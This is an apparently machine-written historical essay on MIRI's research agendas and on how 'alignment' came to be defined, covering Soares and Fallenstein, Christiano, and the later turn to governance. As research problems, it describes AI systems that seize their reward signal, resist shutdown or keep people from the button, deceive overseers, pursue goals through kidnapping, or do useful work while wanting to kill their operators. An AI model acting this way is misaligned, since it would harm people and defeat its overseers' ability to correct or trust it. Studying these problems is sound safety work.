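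"Reliably" sets a higher standard than the wording of the 2001 definition, which had no equivalent term, though Yudkowsky did rule out methods that would work for a while and then fail. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to behave as intended even in situations its programmers had never imagined. They added that a working system that seemed to meet the three challenges would not justify confidence, and that people also needed to understand in theory why it was safe. This understanding is "necessary" in the text that MIRI released on 23 December and "important" in a later copy.

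A larger change is that the agenda defines alignment by the goals a system pursues, whereas Yudkowsky had defined Friendliness by external behaviour. Even his imaginary AI that chose its options alphabetically could have been Friendly, but it would not be aligned, because it is not pursuing anything. In practice the two definitions would rarely give different results, since Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could behave coherently only if it had goals and a model of the world.

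Most of the new definition's moral content is in the word "beneficial", which Soares and Fallenstein do not define. Yudkowsky's older wording required an AI both to benefit humans and not to harm them. An AI that helped most people by harming a few would have failed that test but might count as beneficial. The new wording is also vague about who should benefit. The title refers to human interests, but a footnote leaves open whether an AI should follow the preferences of its operators, of all humans or of "all sapient creatures".

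The definition does not include the third challenge, which is getting a system to accept correction. A system that reliably pursued beneficial goals would not need correcting, so accepting correction helps designers build an aligned system but is not part of what makes it aligned.

Soares and Fallenstein did not always follow their own definition. They wrote that reliable and error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are "aligned with human interests", and that a system with a poor method of making decisions could act badly "even if otherwise aligned". In both passages "aligned" means having the right goals, which is only one of the three challenges. Either passage could cause the misunderstanding that, by Bensinger's account, MIRI wanted to prevent.

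By then the usual definition of Friendly AI had also moved closer to the new term. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, not substantially updated since 2014, defines it as a superintelligence that "produces good, beneficial outcomes rather than harmful ones". The agenda describes nearly the same machine, but in terms of its goals rather than its outcomes. MIRI's readers could have swapped one term for the other without changing their views.

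### World models and the diamond example

Soares and Fallenstein divided the research into six topics, four of which concern the first challenge, "highly reliable agent designs". These four arise largely because textbook theories of reasoning describe an ideal reasoner that stands outside the world and has unlimited time to think, whereas a real AI would be a small part of the world. MIRI's later survey of the same difficulties, *Embedded Agency* (2019), describes agents that must reason about themselves as "just another physical system".

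The topic of realistic world models concerns what it would mean for such an agent to learn about its surroundings correctly. Ray Solomonoff gave an idealised answer in 1964. His agent sees a sequence of ones and zeros, one digit at a time, and has to predict the next digit. It considers every computer program that might be producing the sequence, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and rejects those that contradict the digits seen so far. No computer could carry out this procedure, but it defines good prediction precisely.

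Solomonoff's agent is separate from whatever produces the digits it predicts. An AI inside the world is part of what it reasons about, so it should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to identify those worlds or rank them by simplicity. Soares and Fallenstein called this the problem of naturalized induction.

Marcus Hutter later extended Solomonoff's theory to agents that act as well as predict. Hutter's agent receives a reward as one of its inputs and tries to maximize it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an agent that was very good at this would probably take control of the reward signal and neglect the task the reward was meant to encourage. An agent's score should therefore depend on what happens in the world.

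This requirement led them to imagine rating an AI by how much diamond the world contains after it has acted. The example sets moral philosophy aside, because people disagree about what makes a human life go well but hardly anybody disagrees about what diamond is. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this goal in more detail and defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

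The difficulty comes when the designers try to give this goal to an agent that learns its own model of the world:

1. The designers write a rule that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.
2. The AI searches for the program that best predicts its observations, and adopts that program as its model of the world.
3. To compare two plans, the AI uses the model to work out what each would lead to, and then applies the rule to the results.
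4. The rule refers to carbon atoms, but the model contains only the program's own variables, and none of them has the label "carbon". The AI needs some way of telling which patterns in the variables are carbon atoms.

The designers could try to avoid this by building in a model made of atoms. But the AI might then discover quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects. The rule might match nothing in the new model and give every plan a score of zero, leaving the AI no reason to prefer one plan to another. Or the rule might match some other pattern, and the AI would fill the world with that. The designers cannot simply start with the correct physics, because they may not know it.

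A jeweller who learned some quantum physics would still recognise diamonds. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to specify the step that the jeweller takes without noticing, a problem they called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Peter de Blanc had described the underlying difficulty in a 2011 paper for the Singularity Institute.

The diamond example is good evidence that an AI's designers would face hard problems even if they had settled every moral question. They could agree on a perfect description of a good future and still have no way to connect it to the machine's beliefs about the world. Somebody who wanted "flourishing humans" would have the same problem, and would also have to define flourishing.

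The diamond-making example is weaker evidence that most of the problem lies outside the specification of goals. A tutorial on LessWrong uses the same machine but treats ontology identification as one part of "the value identification problem", the problem of getting the intended goal into an AI. That would place the example under the second of the agenda's challenges, though Soares and Fallenstein put it under the first. Specifying a goal can be a technical problem with no moral content, which the word "friendly" did not suggest.

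### Decisions, logic and smarter successors

Decision theory is the study of what makes one action better than another. An AI could choose an action by working out what would happen after each one and picking the best. But an AI is a computer program that will do only one thing in a given situation, so to evaluate the alternatives it has to reason about a world in which a fixed program does something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein thought there was no satisfactory theory of how to do that.

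The agenda uses the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the difficulty. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. Now suppose an AI is playing an exact copy of itself. Neither can affect the other, so the standard method treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defecting, and both get 1. But the copy will make the same choice, so an AI that took this into account would cooperate and get 2.

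The theory would also have to cover inexact matches, such as an opponent that runs the same method in another programming language or makes the same choice 98% of the time. These cases matter outside games because other people and machines will often act on good predictions of what an AI will do. A 2014 paper had made some progress with programs that read each other's source code, some of which cooperated without letting others exploit them.

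Logical uncertainty concerns facts that an agent could work out in principle but has no time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the machine works also knows where the ball will come out. Real reasoners are often unsure even when they know how the machine works, and an AI would be too whenever it tried to predict what a complicated program would do.

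A theory of logical uncertainty would have to specify the probabilities a limited reasoner should assign to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and how it should revise those probabilities as it learns more. Researchers had proposed several starting points, but one attractive candidate turned out to be impossible for any computer even to approximate.

The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, concerns how an AI can trust a successor smarter than itself, the question behind MIRI's 2013 work on the Löbian obstacle. The name comes from Vinge's view that nobody can predict what smarter minds will do. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that advanced systems would mostly not reason by formal logic, but reported that similar obstacles appeared in early attempts to use probabilities instead.

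### Error tolerance and value learning

The research on error-tolerant designs deals with the third challenge. Programmers can correct an ordinary program by switching it off and editing the code, but a superintelligent system could stop them and would usually have a reason to. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "corrigible" systems that would reason as if they were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and would therefore let people correct them.

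The obvious remedies do not work. An AI that was unsure about morality and learned from people would still resist changes to its method of learning, even though the mistake might be in that method. An AI that lost points for deceiving people would look for deceptions that its designers had not thought to penalise.

MIRI was studying a small version of the problem, in which an AI should shut down when somebody presses a button but should not try to cause or prevent the press. If the AI expects a score of 100 for carrying on and 10 for shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 200, it will try to get somebody to press the button. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed adjusting the scores so that the AI always expects the same score either way and has nothing to gain by interfering. Soares and Fallenstein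 considered this only a partial solution. For example, an AI that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working.

Value learning, the last topic, is closest to what outsiders took Friendly AI to be. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Its makers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but they could not have written down everything that "bad" covers. Even a system that understood what they meant might not act on it, just as people use contraceptives despite knowing that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction.

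Soares and Fallenstein proposed that an AI should learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats in pictures. But examples can mislead. If the designers label scenes of happy people as good, the simplest interpretation may be that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and the AI might build many happy-looking mannequins. It would need to notice which questions its examples had left open and ask about those that matter, such as whether the figures must be human, but not about irrelevant ones, such as whether there must be a breeze.

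Soares and Fallenstein end the topic with the question that CEV was meant to answer, which is what an AI should do when its operators do not know what they ought to want. Of their 15 formally stated open problems, this is the only one they label "philosophical" rather than "technical". They credit Bostrom's book for suggesting that the AI could work out what people would conclude with more information and time. They do not use the name CEV, and they cite neither Yudkowsky's 2004 paper nor *Creating Friendly AI*.

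### What remained of Friendly AI

The word "Friendly" appears once in the document, in the reference list, in the title of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI". Soares and Fallenstein cite this paper in the part on value learning. "Singularity" also appears only in the references, three times, once in the Institute's old name.

The research itself was much less new than the vocabulary:

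| Topic | Open problems in the agenda | Earlier work at the Institute or MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | 2 | De Blanc's 2011 paper on AIs whose model of the world changes |
| Decision theory | 2 | The September 2013 workshop |
| Logical uncertainty | 2 | The November 2012 workshop on probability and logic |
| Vingean reflection | 2 | The 2013 paper on tiling agents, and a chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* on self-improving AI |
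| Error-tolerant designs | 3 | Parts of *Creating Friendly AI* on detecting mistakes and on programmers' corrections |
| Value learning | 4 | "Acquisition" in *Creating Friendly AI*, CEV, and the 2011 paper |

Five of the agenda's six topics had been part of Friendly AI. MIRI had put the workshops and the tiling paper under the heading of Friendly AI mathematics, and Edge's short biography *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* mentions decision theory for self-modifying agents as one of the obstacles to Friendly AI. The connection is least clear for the sixth topic, realistic world models, because De Blanc's title refers to the "value systems" of artificial agents and does not use the term "Friendly AI".

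Eleven of the 15 open problems are outside value learning. Soares and Fallenstein chose questions on which researchers could make progress at once, which few others were studying, and which would help with safe systems in particular, so the list was not meant to represent the whole problem. They left out program verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves correctly, because many people already worked on it, though they considered it crucial. The count therefore seems to give only limited support to MIRI's view that "Friendly" gave a misleading idea of the subject, and the part about values might still be the hardest.

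The agenda also included only questions that people could not safely leave to future AI systems. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to improve its own vision, so people need not perfect computer vision first. But an AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to correct them. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, explained these criteria on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He gave two examples of the research, corrigibility and value learning, and left out decision theory and logic. These two were the easiest for a general reader to connect with safety, but they accounted for fewer than half of the agenda's open problems.

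Soares and Fallenstein knew that some people thought the rest of the agenda sounded like general AI theory, and they accepted that progress on it might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They argued that somebody could build a powerful AI from methods that worked for reasons nobody understood, but probably not an aligned one.

### The change of title in 2016

The agenda is now better known as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI announced this title on 15 July 2016, in a note added to its original announcement, because a publisher planned to include the agenda in a book the following year, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. MIRI had dropped the word "Singularity" from its own name three and a half years before the note.

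MIRI said the new title would help distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning, whose working title was still "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". When MIRI (2016) first announced the second agenda in May, it had called the first only its "pre-existing research agenda". The need to distinguish the two agendas explains the words "Agent Foundations", but MIRI gave no reason for replacing "Superintelligence" with "Machine Intelligence", a phrase from its own name.

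The revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), still defines "superintelligence" in its first paragraph and ends by calling for work on "superintelligence alignment". The title most likely uses "machine intelligence" because it was meant for computer scientists, but there is no direct evidence for this.

They kept the definition of "aligned" and the six topics, and changed a good deal around them:

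- A new footnote to the definition suggests that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, since they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or of sentient machines.
- They corrected one of the passages that used "aligned" to mean only having the right goals. Reliable designs are now beneficial only if the agent "actually pursues desirable outcomes".
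- "The Value Learning Problem" became "Value Specification", which names the task and leaves the method open.
- They had written that smarter-than-human AI would come "barring catastrophe", and now made it depend on progress continuing "unabated".
- They moved the reasons for choosing the topics to the front, and shortened the closing discussion. Progress on theory would make aligned systems "markedly" easier to design, where it had been "drastically".

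Most of these changes make the agenda more cautious. They could also mislead people about the agenda's history, because the revised version keeps the original report number and date. MIRI's web page for the agenda and its supporting papers, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists the overview under its new title with the date 2014. The old title appears there only on the annotated bibliography.

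### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy conducted an unusually thorough review for its 2016 grant. MIRI chose the five results it considered its best recent work. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assessed the written work. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

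All five results concerned highly reliable agent designs, and four were about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress", and compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The reviewers considered most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive, though one praised a paper on building self-reference into a proof-checking program.

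Open Philanthropy's advisers also generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI, though Open Philanthropy called this judgement especially tentative. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead.

One reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI any funding was that MIRI had explained the "value alignment problem" in depth as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention to it. MIRI's subject was then Friendly AI, so Open Philanthropy was praising the old work in the new vocabulary. It valued MIRI's account of the danger more than the mathematics meant to address it. It also complained that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. If so, adopting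 a more neutral term had not been enough to repair MIRI's reputation.

In its public response, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. It had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without long conversations. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made real progress, which makes the prediction hard to weigh as evidence.

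Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, replied in detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Several reviewers had objected that real AI systems would not reason by proving theorems. Soares agreed that such systems almost certainly would not, but explained that MIRI used logic because it was the best tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". If an ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, he expected a practical approximation of it to fail too.

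He also explained why he considered logical uncertainty and decision theory so basic. Let *f* be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. Building an AI then amounts to finding an action for which *f* is large. Human values are needed only to define "good", while decision theory is needed to define "if the AI takes it" and logical uncertainty to search for a good action without calculating every result.

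Soares thought that two of the papers, which the reviewers had found unimportant, mattered mainly in combination. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns. For example, a reasoner who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3. The simple methods for each seemed incompatible, and trying to combine them led to a more general result, "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet published.

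He traced the remaining disagreement with the advisers to two questions. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. The five papers could not settle either question. Yudkowsky, in comments written before the reviews, was more modest about the mathematics. He thought that when MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, "we're flailing around", and that most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they were unsolved.

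The following year Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support, with $3.75 million over three years.

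## What "alignment" came to mean, 2015 to 2026

The word "alignment" spread more widely than the definition Soares and Fallenstein gave it in 2014. By the end of 2018, researchers were using it for several different problems, and MIRI itself had moved away from that definition.

### From beneficial goals to the operators' interests

MIRI published its second agenda, on machine learning, in July 2016. Machine learning systems learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. In it, Taylor and colleagues asked which design principles would best ensure that the behaviour of such systems was "aligned with the interests of the operators".

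In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had defined an aligned system by its goals. The new definition was about behaviour, as Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI had been, and it replaced "beneficial" with the interests of whoever runs the system. An AI that faithfully served a gang of thieves could meet the new definition but not the 2014 one.

Taylor and colleagues imagined a team asking an advanced system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and sift through possible remedies, but would reject a plan to cover the world with robotic laboratories, which might find a cure sooner but would damage the biosphere. Both plans fit the instruction "find a cure". The eight topics in the agenda cover both writing objectives that match what people intend and building systems that do little harm when the objective is wrong. One topic is "mild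 optimization", getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal fairly well.

Taylor and colleagues introduced another topic with an old story, which they called a parable, about the US army training a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had learned to judge the weather. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, told them that something similar had happened in his own laboratory, where a program learned to classify insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask how to classify one.

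They also ruled out solutions that depended on the system not knowing some fact it could discover, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. The agenda had new methods and a new audience but kept that part of Friendly AI.

*AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published on Arbital, defined alignment much more widely, as the whole topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky treated "good" as a placeholder for ideas that people were still debating. He chose "alignment" to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers point a rocket, but his definition also covers forecasting how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. The topics filed under *AI alignment* on Arbital include arms races and whether a machine might contain unhappy simulated people. Russell's "value alignment problem", matching an AI's preferences to human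 ones, became the main part of a larger subject.

### The two strawberries

MIRI also wanted an example that would keep people from treating alignment as a branch of ethics. Yudkowsky described one on the writer Sam Harris's podcast, in a conversation that appears on MIRI's website as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). The task is to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate.

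Nobody knows how to do this, so an AI would have to invent new biotechnology, which a weak system could not do. But the task involves no deep question about what makes a human life go well. Yudkowsky thought that doing it without destroying the universe involved 90% of the difficulty of alignment, "if not 99%".

Yudkowsky expected trouble because an AI that cared only about the strawberries would try to make success as certain as possible. It might build other superintelligent machines to help, stop people from switching it off, or surround the plate with giant fortresses. He considered these a small part of the problem, and thought the deeper difficulty was that nobody knew how to give a very capable AI any chosen goal. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who spread their genes, but people have hundreds of smaller aims rather than the explicit aim of spreading their genes. He expected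 something similar from gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Training an AI hard on one objective could produce a general intelligence with a different goal.

The agenda's diamond example had also set morality aside, but it concerned how to connect a goal to the machine's picture of the world. The strawberry task also requires the machine to do nothing else afterward. One critic on LessWrong thought this made it a poor test, because around 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about human life would be reluctant to copy a strawberry and then stand by. The critic has a point. A machine could fail the test because its goals were beneficial, and having beneficial goals is what made a system aligned in the 2014 sense. The test fits a different ideal, a machine that people can direct at a task and that stops when it has finished.

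Soares (2017) used an even humbler example, a machine told to fill a cauldron, to introduce engineers at Google to the problem of aligning AI with "operators' goals."

### Why CEV receded as a first goal

MIRI kept Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, but moved it to a later stage. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if its makers are sure they can aim it at a very complicated target. It might suit a project's second AI, but the first should be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs for its users.

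The case against trying CEV first is mostly about how much would have to work at once:

- A CEV machine would act on its own, indefinitely, which makes mistakes harder to catch.
- Terms like "know more" already involve judgements about values, so programmers could not simply write the goal down. They would probably need a system that could learn goals, then teach it to do what people mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV.
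- All of this would have to go right the first time anybody built a machine smarter than people. If such machines were 20 years away or less, there would be too little time to prepare.

A Task AGI is less demanding to align. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* points out that it could ask its users questions before and during a task, and that each task would have an end. Bostrom called such a machine a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues its own long-term plans.

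Bensinger later gave deep learning as another reason. The kind of AI that was succeeding was much harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001, and it was improving too quickly for anyone to settle the details of CEV. MIRI came to think that the first aligned AI should do only the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world, and that the rest could wait. It called such an action a "pivotal act".

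In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky became more doubtful about the plan, even with plenty of time. The note concerned one way of combining people's wishes, in which everybody bargains and, if the bargaining fails, a lottery picks one person to decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would accept almost any bargain to avoid it, so the 1% could demand nearly everything. Thomas Cederborg had pointed this out, and Yudkowsky agreed that it ruled out the lottery. He added that people who could overlook such a flaw, possibly including himself, were not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

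By then, Yudkowsky had greatly lowered his standard for success. In a 2022 essay, of which MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition, he distinguished an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want, as in CEV, from one that does not but still lets people correct it. He thought the first was out of reach because its target was too complicated for a first attempt. He thought the second was out of reach because it conflicted with capable reasoning, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. He compared it to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on its training examples and then revert on new ones. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to bring the shutdown about.

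He therefore asked only for an AI that could perform a pivotal act with a reasonable chance of not killing everyone. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he wrote. In 2001, by contrast, a Friendly AI had to benefit people and not harm them.

### Russell, Christiano and the Alignment Forum

Russell continued to use "value alignment" for the problem of giving machines objectives that match human values, but later wrote of "provably beneficial AI" and then of "the problem of control". A LessWrong contributor who traced the history concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI's.

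The most influential of those uses came from Christiano, who had taken up the word in 2017 at Bensinger's suggestion and later thought he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger meant by it. On 7 April 2018 he published his own definition. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if:

**A is trying to do what H wants it to do.**

Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to foresee a side effect, and still be aligned. An AI that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, when the owner prefers oranges, has made a mistake, but its motive was right. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Working out what is truly good for people and locking an AI in a secure box are separate problems.

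He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", since nobody could say exactly what it means for a machine to try, or what a person wants. He wanted it to separate the most urgent problem from others that would need different methods. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had started a newsletter on alignment that same month, defended the division. He argued that an AI with the right motive might still make mistakes, but that those mistakes were much less likely to cause human extinction.

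Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought Christiano's definition would make some dangers look less important by excluding them from "alignment". A well-meaning AI could give people power so quickly that their moral judgement failed to keep up, or give them wrong but very persuasive arguments about what they ought to want. Shah replied that a well-motivated AI could see for itself that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Dai answered that an AI could not tell which steps were irreversible in the sense that mattered unless it already knew a good deal about those values.

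Another critic asked where to draw the line between an AI that misunderstands what its user wants and one that pursues something unrelated. Both would do the wrong thing, and telling them apart required examining the AI's motives, which nobody knew how to do reliably.

Dai also argued that MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense first, and that its definition should have priority. Christiano thought the Arbital definition "absurdly broad" because nearly everybody in AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes, and so would count as working on alignment. He saw the 2014 agenda's "reliably pursues beneficial goals" as close to his own meaning. He was right that the agenda defined alignment by goals, but its standard was stricter than his, since an assistant who tries to help and keeps failing does not reliably pursue anything beneficial.

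Christiano himself used "alignment" more broadly at least once, in *AI alignment topics*, which described research he wanted to fund as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". He eventually gave his narrower idea its own name, "intent alignment", which he used on the AI risk podcast AXRP in 2021.

Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018) had already found no single accepted definition of alignment, although Christiano's had gained some ground. A month earlier, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. Like Christiano's definition, theirs concerned a user rather than humanity at large, but unlike his, it was about what the machine does.

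The word also became part of a forum's name in 2018, when the programmers who ran LessWrong built the AI Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a trial version opened on 10 July and the finished site on 29 October. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, for which MIRI had sought an academically respectable name four years earlier. MIRI helped move the old posts across.

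The organisers wanted a wider scope than the old forum's, because agent foundations, MIRI's line of research, was only "one particular paradigm" (*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*). They also wanted to attract newcomers. Anybody could comment through LessWrong, and members could promote the best contributions to the forum (Habryka 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The site opened with three series of introductory essays. A MIRI series on embedded agency came first, and Christiano's definition was reposted soon afterwards as part of the same programme, so new readers encountered both MIRI's research and Christiano's meaning of "alignment".

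### An AI that means harm but cannot do any

The definitions usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose an AI wants to kill its operators, who know this and have limited its abilities so that it can never succeed. It does useful work for them because that is the best way left to get some of what it wants.

| Whose sense | Is this AI aligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | No | Its goals are not beneficial |
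| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Arguably | Its behaviour serves the operators, but it still has a reason to deceive them |
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Yes, while the limits hold | Running it has good results |
| Russell | No | Its objective conflicts with human values |
| Christiano, 2018 | No | It is not trying to do what the operators want |
| MIRI's *AGI Ruin* | Yes, if it can perform a pivotal act | There are survivors |

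Bensinger accepted the odd result and called the attempt to make such an AI work for people a "pretty central example of alignment research", although he was not optimistic about it. Another reader found it incongruous to call a machine aligned if it might "desperately crave murdering all of us", and the reply was that many political alliances are like that.

Bensinger's boundary is less clear when the restraint is outside the machine. He did not normally count cutting an AI's computer off from the internet as alignment research, because it changes the AI's surroundings rather than its mind. But in his account of the institute's history, he wrote that MIRI's idea of the alignment problem had included confining an AI this way. The result that matters, nobody dying, is the same whether the restraint is inside or outside the machine, so a definition by outcomes gives no obvious reason to treat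 the two differently.

### The dispute over the word

Bensinger blamed the confusion on a failure to coordinate. Russell and MIRI had both adopted "alignment" in 2014 without noticing that they meant different things by "Friendly AI", the term it replaced. Bensinger said he had given up on a uniform meaning and only asked people to say whether they meant "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment".

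He still defended the second. He wanted researchers to focus on what happens to people and to use any technique that helps, including ones that do not try to change an AI's intentions. He thought this idea needed a word, while people who wanted to talk about good intentions already had "benevolent" and "well-intentioned". "Aligned" did not have to imply good intentions, since mechanics align parts that have no intentions, and Russia and China can be aligned without caring much about each other.

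Christiano's objection about breadth is serious, and Bensinger partly answered it. He described alignment research as AI research that makes it possible to "safely do ambitious things" with sufficiently capable AI. This definition excludes most ordinary work on making AI more useful, but it leaves open who decides which ambitious things to do.

Other critics thought the word concealed that question. One LessWrong writer proposed splitting alignment into "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The writer argued that nearly all technical work was on aimability, but that the public took "aligned" to mean "good". Respondents to informal Twitter polls split fairly evenly between the two meanings. The writer compared the term to putting the engineers who design car engines and the programmers who write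 navigation software into a single field of "Gud Car Studies". The writer also feared that if the field had no word for goalcraft, someone unscrupulous would choose the goals.

Yudkowsky's early term for goalcraft was the "content" of Friendly AI. MIRI then played down the question of content because it feared the question would dominate the discussion. The goalcraft writer was complaining partly about MIRI's success in doing this.

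An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the word "alignment". Its writer had asked Twitter followers whether they would want an AI aligned with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one producing the most well-being. About 70% of those who gave an opinion said no, though the writer guessed that most of them were sympathetic to the theory. The writer argued that if even supporters of utilitarianism did not want an AI to follow it exclusively, the aim should be to keep AI under human control. Another contributor doubted that aligning AI with human values would be good, because those values had produced war, slavery and the mass killing of animals.

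Several people proposed going back to "safety". One wanted to keep "alignment" for intentions and call the larger goal "AI existential safety", so that nobody would assume alignment was the only way to reach it. An economist who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College found "AI safety" far clearer to newcomers. The objection to "AI safety", also raised in the 2012 debate over the Institute's name, was that it made people think of self-driving cars. A researcher answered that this was out of date because the leading laboratories now did little work on cars.

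MIRI's own use of the word drew a more political criticism. One reader pointed out that an AI that ended the danger by performing a few very difficult tasks would be a "superintelligent weapon system", since it would impose its makers' will on everybody else. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a "pivotal act" was an AI destroying the specialised chips on which other AIs run. He did not recommend this, and meant it only to show how much power would be needed. Bensinger had a gentler plan, in which an aligned AI would help create fast digital copies of human minds, which would do the remaining work. But he no longer thought any pivotal act was the best way forward, because alignment now looked too difficult to him. He favoured international agreements to ban dangerous AI.

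### MIRI's turn from research to public argument

MIRI had reached the same position in stages. By its own account, the first change came in 2017, when its leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon and tried a new line of research that involved much more engineering. In 2020 they decided that neither their own work nor the field's was likely to succeed in time. Money was not the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

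Outsiders found it hard to judge the research of those years. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader who understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of helping others build dangerous AI asked for at least a rough account of it. A MIRI employee replied that people may have overestimated how much MIRI withheld.

After the success of ChatGPT, MIRI began speaking to the general public in 2023. In 2024 it enlarged its communications staff and started a team to study technical questions in AI governance. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. Reviewers were divided.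 MIRI (2025) said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect, though several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking.

The governance team works on what a ban would involve. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. MIRI prefers the one in which they first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict it, and later agree to halt the most advanced work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts the terms of such a treaty, which would leave people free to use current, safe AI.

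MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly ten times its 2013 spending. For 2026 it expected to spend about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of the governance work, and MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of technical work on alignment. These priorities reverse its 2013 strategy. Donors have been slower to support the change, and MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million goal.

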